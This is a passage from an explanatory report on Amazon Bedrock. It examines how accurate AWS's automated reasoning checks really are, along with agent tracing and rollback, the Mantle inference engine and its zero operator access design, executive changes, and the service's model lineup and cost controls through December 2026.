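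Single words can be ambiguous too. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) gives the example of "positive", which some people use to include zero, and warns that models sometimes leave out part of a statement. Bedrock has several models translate the text and compares the results. This catches mistakes that only one model makes, but all of them may misread a sentence in the same way. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) points out that no program can fully settle whether a translation is right, because only the writer knows what the text was meant to say.

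A "valid" result also covers only the parts of an answer for which the policy has variables. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who says he can hand in homework late because he has a fake doctor's note. If no variable records whether a note is genuine, the checks may still return "valid". AWS tells customers to look at the list of untranslated text that comes with each result. In June 2026 it added tools that rewrite variable descriptions to reduce ambiguous translations, according to its *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026).

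### The 99.9% figure

SiliconANGLE reported that the verifier flags an answer for human review if it can't reach 99.9% confidence, but AWS's documentation describes no such rule. Customers set the threshold, anywhere from 0 to 1, and "confidence" means the share of translating models that agree, not the probability that the answer is right. With three models, as in the researchers' tests, a threshold of 99.9% would mean that all three had to agree. The checks return findings for the customer's own software to act on. They don't block answers or send them to a person.

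AWS usually gives a figure of 99% for its automated reasoning checks, but defines the figure in different ways. In August 2025 it promised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses", and it was still advertising 99% accuracy in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). The *Amazon Bedrock FAQs* say the checks identify "up to 99% of the valid statements", which would mean they can recognise almost every correct answer.

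The researchers' results don't support that last version. An and colleagues ran 563 question-and-answer pairs through the checks three times each, which gave 1,689 decisions:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Decisions that did not wrongly approve an answer ("soundness") | 99.4% (all but 10 of 1,689) |
| Approvals that were right | 94.4% (169 of 179) |
| Correct answers that the checks approved | 14.9% (169 of 1,131) |

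Soundness can make a checker look better than it is, because one that approved nothing would score 100%. An and colleagues acknowledge that the measure favours cautious checkers, and argue that in a regulated industry a wrong approval does far more harm than referring a correct answer to a member of staff. That is reasonable for a bank, but its staff would have to handle a great many referrals. The only system in their comparison to reach 99.9% was a competitor called LINC, which approved only 6.6% of correct answers.

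These tests used rules that no person had corrected. For the Ryanair policy, several hours of human correction raised the share of correct answers approved from 25% to 45.5%, with no wrong approvals. That test had only 62 cases, some of which the researchers had already used while correcting the rules. They also had a chatbot rewrite its answers using feedback from the checks. On policies from six businesses, the share of answers that passed those same checks rose from 9% to 46% after three rounds. Each check took 5 to 15 seconds on average, a noticeable wait in a live chat.

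Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) published the first version of the paper that November, four months after the interviews. They claimed soundness above 99% in that version too. Neither the paper nor AWS's documentation supports the figure of 99.9%, and Deo is not quoted as using it.

### Keeping a record of what agents do

Checking single answers is not enough when an agent takes many steps, some of which change a company's data. Deo told SiliconANGLE that "we'll need agent evaluation, lineage tracing, rollback tools", and compared them to the history in Git, the software programmers use to record changes to their code and return to earlier versions. Evaluation tests whether an agent does its job well. Lineage tracing records which data, models and tools led to a result, so a lender could find out why an agent rejected an application. Rollback tools undo what an agent has done.

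According to the article, AWS already logged every Bedrock prompt and response, which Deo conceded was only a start. This may overstate the logging, since AWS tells customers who want it to switch it on themselves. AWS has since added tools for evaluating and tracing agents. Rollback is the hardest of the three, and the comparison with Git fits it least well. A company can restore a customer's record to an earlier version, but it can't unsend an email and may not be able to recover a payment.

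## Bedrock's rebuilding and changes of leadership, 2025–2026

In early 2025 AWS was having trouble running Bedrock reliably. Customers repeatedly got error messages and sometimes waited weeks for computing capacity, according to unnamed people cited in The Information's *How Six AWS Engineers Rebuilt Bedrock to Challenge Microsoft*.

Deo gave a much more confident picture in interviews published that July. "Speed is our advantage," he told SiliconANGLE, and neither of its two articles mentions errors or waiting times. Asked about capacity in the longer one, Deo pointed to Amazon's own chips. The reporter suggested that AWS could keep up its pace, citing the seven models and four cost-saving features it had added in six months. But those figures count only launches, and new models do little for customers who keep getting errors. AWS may have fixed some of the problems by July, since The Information's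 account concerns the start of the year.

### What Mantle changed

AWS rebuilt the part of Bedrock that runs the models. It called the new inference engine Mantle, and Peter DeSantis, then a senior vice president at AWS, presented it in December 2025 at re:Invent, the company's annual conference. *AWS re:Invent 2025 keynote with Peter DeSantis and Dave Brown*, a summary of the session, lists four stages in answering a request: turning the prompt into tokens, processing them, generating the answer, and turning the answer back into text. The stages put different demands on the machines, so it is hard to keep all the machines busy without making someone wait.

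Mantle gives each customer a separate queue, so a surge of requests from one shouldn't slow down the others. Customers can also mark requests as priority, standard or flex, depending on how urgently they need an answer. Another component, Journal, is for fault tolerance, so that work can continue when something breaks, according to DEV Community's *AWS re:Invent 2025*.

Mantle also manages capacity automatically in "unified pools", which allows higher default quotas (limits on how much a customer can send in a given time), according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models* (2026). AWS doesn't describe there how it divides a pool, but sharing can reduce the number of machines needed. Suppose two models each need 100 machines at their busiest and 40 the rest of the time. With separate capacity, they need 200 machines in total. A shared pool needs only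 140 if their busy hours never coincide, but still needs 200 if they do.

A Meetup event listing for AWS users gives the default quotas as 100 million tokens and 10,000 requests a minute. A customer who reached both limits at once would average 10,000 tokens a request. The listing isn't official documentation, and a quota limits usage without guaranteeing that machines will be available.

It is hard to tell how far Mantle solved the problems of early 2025, because AWS's announcement gives no error rates or waiting times from before and after the change. Pooling makes better use of machines but doesn't add any, and in December 2026 Amazon still described dedicated AI computing capacity as "constrained due to surging demand".

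Mantle also made it easier to bring existing software to Bedrock. It accepts requests in the formats that OpenAI and Anthropic use for their own services, so a programmer whose application already works with OpenAI may need to change little more than the web address it contacts. In 2023, moving between models on Bedrock usually meant rewriting part of the request. Customers still need to test their prompts on a new model, because two models can respond differently to the same request.

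The older system remained in use alongside Mantle. AWS's *Try the new console experience in Amazon Bedrock* introduced a separate web console for Mantle in 13 regions, but directed customers to the existing console to manage Guardrails, Knowledge Bases, Agents and fine-tuning.

### Keeping AWS staff away from customers' data

Bedrock already withheld prompts and answers from the companies that made the models. AWS staff could get temporary access to systems holding customer data if a task required it, and AWS logged and audited what they did. In Mantle, AWS removed the technical means for staff to get this access, a design it calls "zero operator access".

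AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* describes how this works:

1. The customer's prompt travels to Mantle in encrypted form.
2. The machines that process it have none of the usual tools for logging in remotely, so an engineer can't open a session and look around.
3. Mantle accepts a software update only after verifying a digital signature, which is meant to ensure that only approved code runs.
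4. A security component in the machines that handle prompts produces signed measurements of the software, as evidence that nobody has altered it.

This is stronger than a rule against looking, because a curious or careless employee cannot break it. But it still depends on AWS. A signature shows that AWS approved the code, not that the code is free of mistakes, and the post cites no outside audit.

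The post identifies Anthony Liguori, an AWS vice president and distinguished engineer, as Mantle's lead engineer. The Information's headline credits six engineers with the rebuilding. There is no evidence that Deo designed Mantle or led the work, although he spoke for Bedrock in the year AWS announced it.

### Departures and appointments

Vasi Philomin, the vice president with the strongest claim to having created Bedrock, left Amazon in June 2025 after eight years. Rajesh Sheth, who had overseen an AWS storage service, took over some of his responsibilities, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Amazon loses an AWS generative AI boss as tech talent shuffle* (2025). An Amazon spokesman did not specify which, and noted that other vice presidents also worked on generative AI. SiliconANGLE was calling Deo head of Bedrock a few weeks later, but these reports don't establish that he succeeded Philomin.

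Other executives took charge of agents. Swami Sivasubramanian, who announced Bedrock in 2023, now leads AWS's work on them, and his team launched AgentCore, a set of Bedrock tools for running agents, according to Amazon's *Swami Sivasubramanian, Vice President of Agentic AI, AWS*. David Richardson, who returned to AWS from the payments company Stripe, took over AgentCore and Bedrock's tool for building agents, according to CRN's *AWS Hires Two Vice Presidents To Drive Agentic AI*.

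Matt Wood returned to AWS in May 2026 in the new job of chief AI and technology officer, after 19 months at the professional services firm PwC. GeekWire's *AWS veteran Matt Wood returns to cloud giant in new role* reports that he answers to the chief marketing officer, works directly with customers, and passes their needs on to the product teams. He is therefore another public advocate for Bedrock, but the announcement did not put him in charge of it. His speaker biography, Cohesity's *Dr. Matt Wood*, says he "previously helped build, launch, or scale" several AWS products, including Bedrock. Because of the "or", this claim is as vague about his role as the similar ones in Deo's and Philomin's biographies are about theirs.

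The most senior change came at the end of July 2026, when Dave Brown, who ran AWS's computing and machine learning services, left after nearly 19 years. Dave Treadwell, who had led the technology behind Amazon's online shop, replaced him on 1 August. In that job, AWS chief executive Matt Garman wrote, Treadwell had been one of AWS's "largest, and most vocal customers". Garman, Brown and Treadwell mention neither Bedrock nor Deo in the memos announcing the change.

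### Deo's changing titles

In 2023, podcasts introduced Deo as general manager of Bedrock, and TMTPost still used that title in April 2024. On 11 July 2025, SiliconANGLE called him "director of product, AWS Bedrock". Two days later, it called him "head of Amazon Bedrock and generative artificial intelligence" for AWS.

These titles could mean that Deo's job had narrowed by 2025. A general manager in his position was responsible for both engineering and product management, whereas a director of product would normally be responsible only for product management. But the undated profile on TWIML AI gives his title as "General Manager/Director", so "director" may always have been his rank.

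"Head of generative AI" is the least reliable of the three. Several vice presidents at AWS were responsible for generative AI, and the phrase is the reporter's description of Deo, not a title AWS is quoted as giving him. "Director of product" is the safer description for 2025.

The SiliconANGLE interview of 13 July 2025 is the latest dated source that confirms his position. No known source from 2026 shows whether he still works on Bedrock, has moved to another job at Amazon or has left the company.

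### What became of his expectations

Deo said in July 2025 that companies would need tools to evaluate agents and to trace and undo their actions. At re:Invent that December, AWS added evaluation tools to AgentCore, along with policies that limit what an agent may do, according to Constellation Research's *AWS re:Invent 2025* (2025).

AWS has made progress on what Deo called "lineage tracing". By late 2025 AgentCore could record an agent's activity in OpenTelemetry, a widely used open format, according to *Think in Context*. Such a record covers much of what Deo meant by the term. At its New York conference in 2026, AWS (2026) announced further tools for finding and fixing failures in agents that customers are already using.

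Deo's forecast was accurate, except that there is no evidence so far of a general tool for rolling back an agent's work. The forecast is a fairly weak test of his foresight, because an executive is likely to know what his own company is planning. Sivasubramanian's team deserves the credit for building AgentCore.

Deo also expected inference costs to decide whether customers used AI widely. On 1 December 2026 AWS announced new cost controls. Kelly (2026) reports in *AWS eyes AI cost savings with new cost controls* that AWS was responding to the rising cost of inference as more companies adopted agents. Caching, batch processing and the other savings Deo listed in 2025 had evidently not solved the problem.

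The controls are part of Bedrock Gateway. Administrators choose which models each person or group can use and set a spending limit in dollars. When a group reaches its limit, an administrator can block further spending. The controls build on a February 2026 change that let customers divide their work into projects with separate access rules and cost labels, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces OpenAI-compatible Projects API* (2026). A hard limit makes the bill predictable but could stop an agent halfway through a job, so companies will need to decide which work can run over budget.

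At the same time, AWS announced "smart routing," which sends simpler requests to cheaper models, like the router Deo promoted in 2025. According to EconoTimes' *AWS Expands Bedrock With Access Controls* (2026), it can cut costs by up to 50% compared with using the strongest available model for every request, but only selected customers can try it so far.

If the strongest model costs $10 per thousand requests and a cheaper one costs $2, a company that sends every request to the strongest model would have to move 62.5% of them to the cheaper one to halve its bill. A company that already uses cheap models for easy work would save less.

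Deo's prediction that customers would increasingly combine models in one workflow is harder to check. AWS has adopted the idea, writing in September 2026 that the interesting question was no longer just how smart a model is but "which model fits this step, at this cost, at this latency?" That shows what AWS wants to sell, but figures on how many customers combine models would be better evidence. Deo's forecast of a multibillion-dollar company run by one person is still unresolved.

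### Bedrock in December 2026

Ruba Borno, who runs AWS's partner business, says Bedrock now offers more than a hundred models (Haranas, 2026, *AWS Rejects AI Model Monopoly, Backs OpenAI And Anthropic Models*). Borno also makes the argument Deo made in 2023, that no one model is best for everything.

The most important addition is OpenAI, whose models were missing in 2024. Scott Rosecrans, a former AWS sales executive who moved to OpenAI, said the question he heard most often at AWS was when OpenAI's models would come to Bedrock. CRN's *5 Huge AWS Departures And Hires Of 2026* (2026) reports that Amazon and OpenAI announced a broader partnership in February 2026, with Amazon investing $50 billion in OpenAI. GPT-5.5 came to Bedrock in limited preview later that year, and AWS added several GPT-6 models between September and November. Amazon now has a financial interest in both OpenAI and Anthropic,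 so it has less reason to favour Claude over GPT.

Customers can also hand over more of the work of running agents. AWS opened a public preview of Bedrock Managed Agents, powered by OpenAI, around the start of October 2026. On 2 December Amazon announced a preview of Claude Managed Agents for Amazon Bedrock, which combines AWS's security and access controls with Anthropic's agent harness, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task step by step. Both services save programmers from building such software themselves. But because each is designed around one developer's models, a company that relies on either will probably find it harder to switch to another developer's. Deo had presented the freedom to switch as Bedrock's main attraction.

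Amazon also began offering Claude inside customers' own data centres through Bedrock. The customer provides the space and power, and AWS installs and runs the machines. The service is for governments, banks and others that have to keep certain data on their own premises. Amazon named Akbank, Forlex and Petrobras as organisations "looking to" use it.
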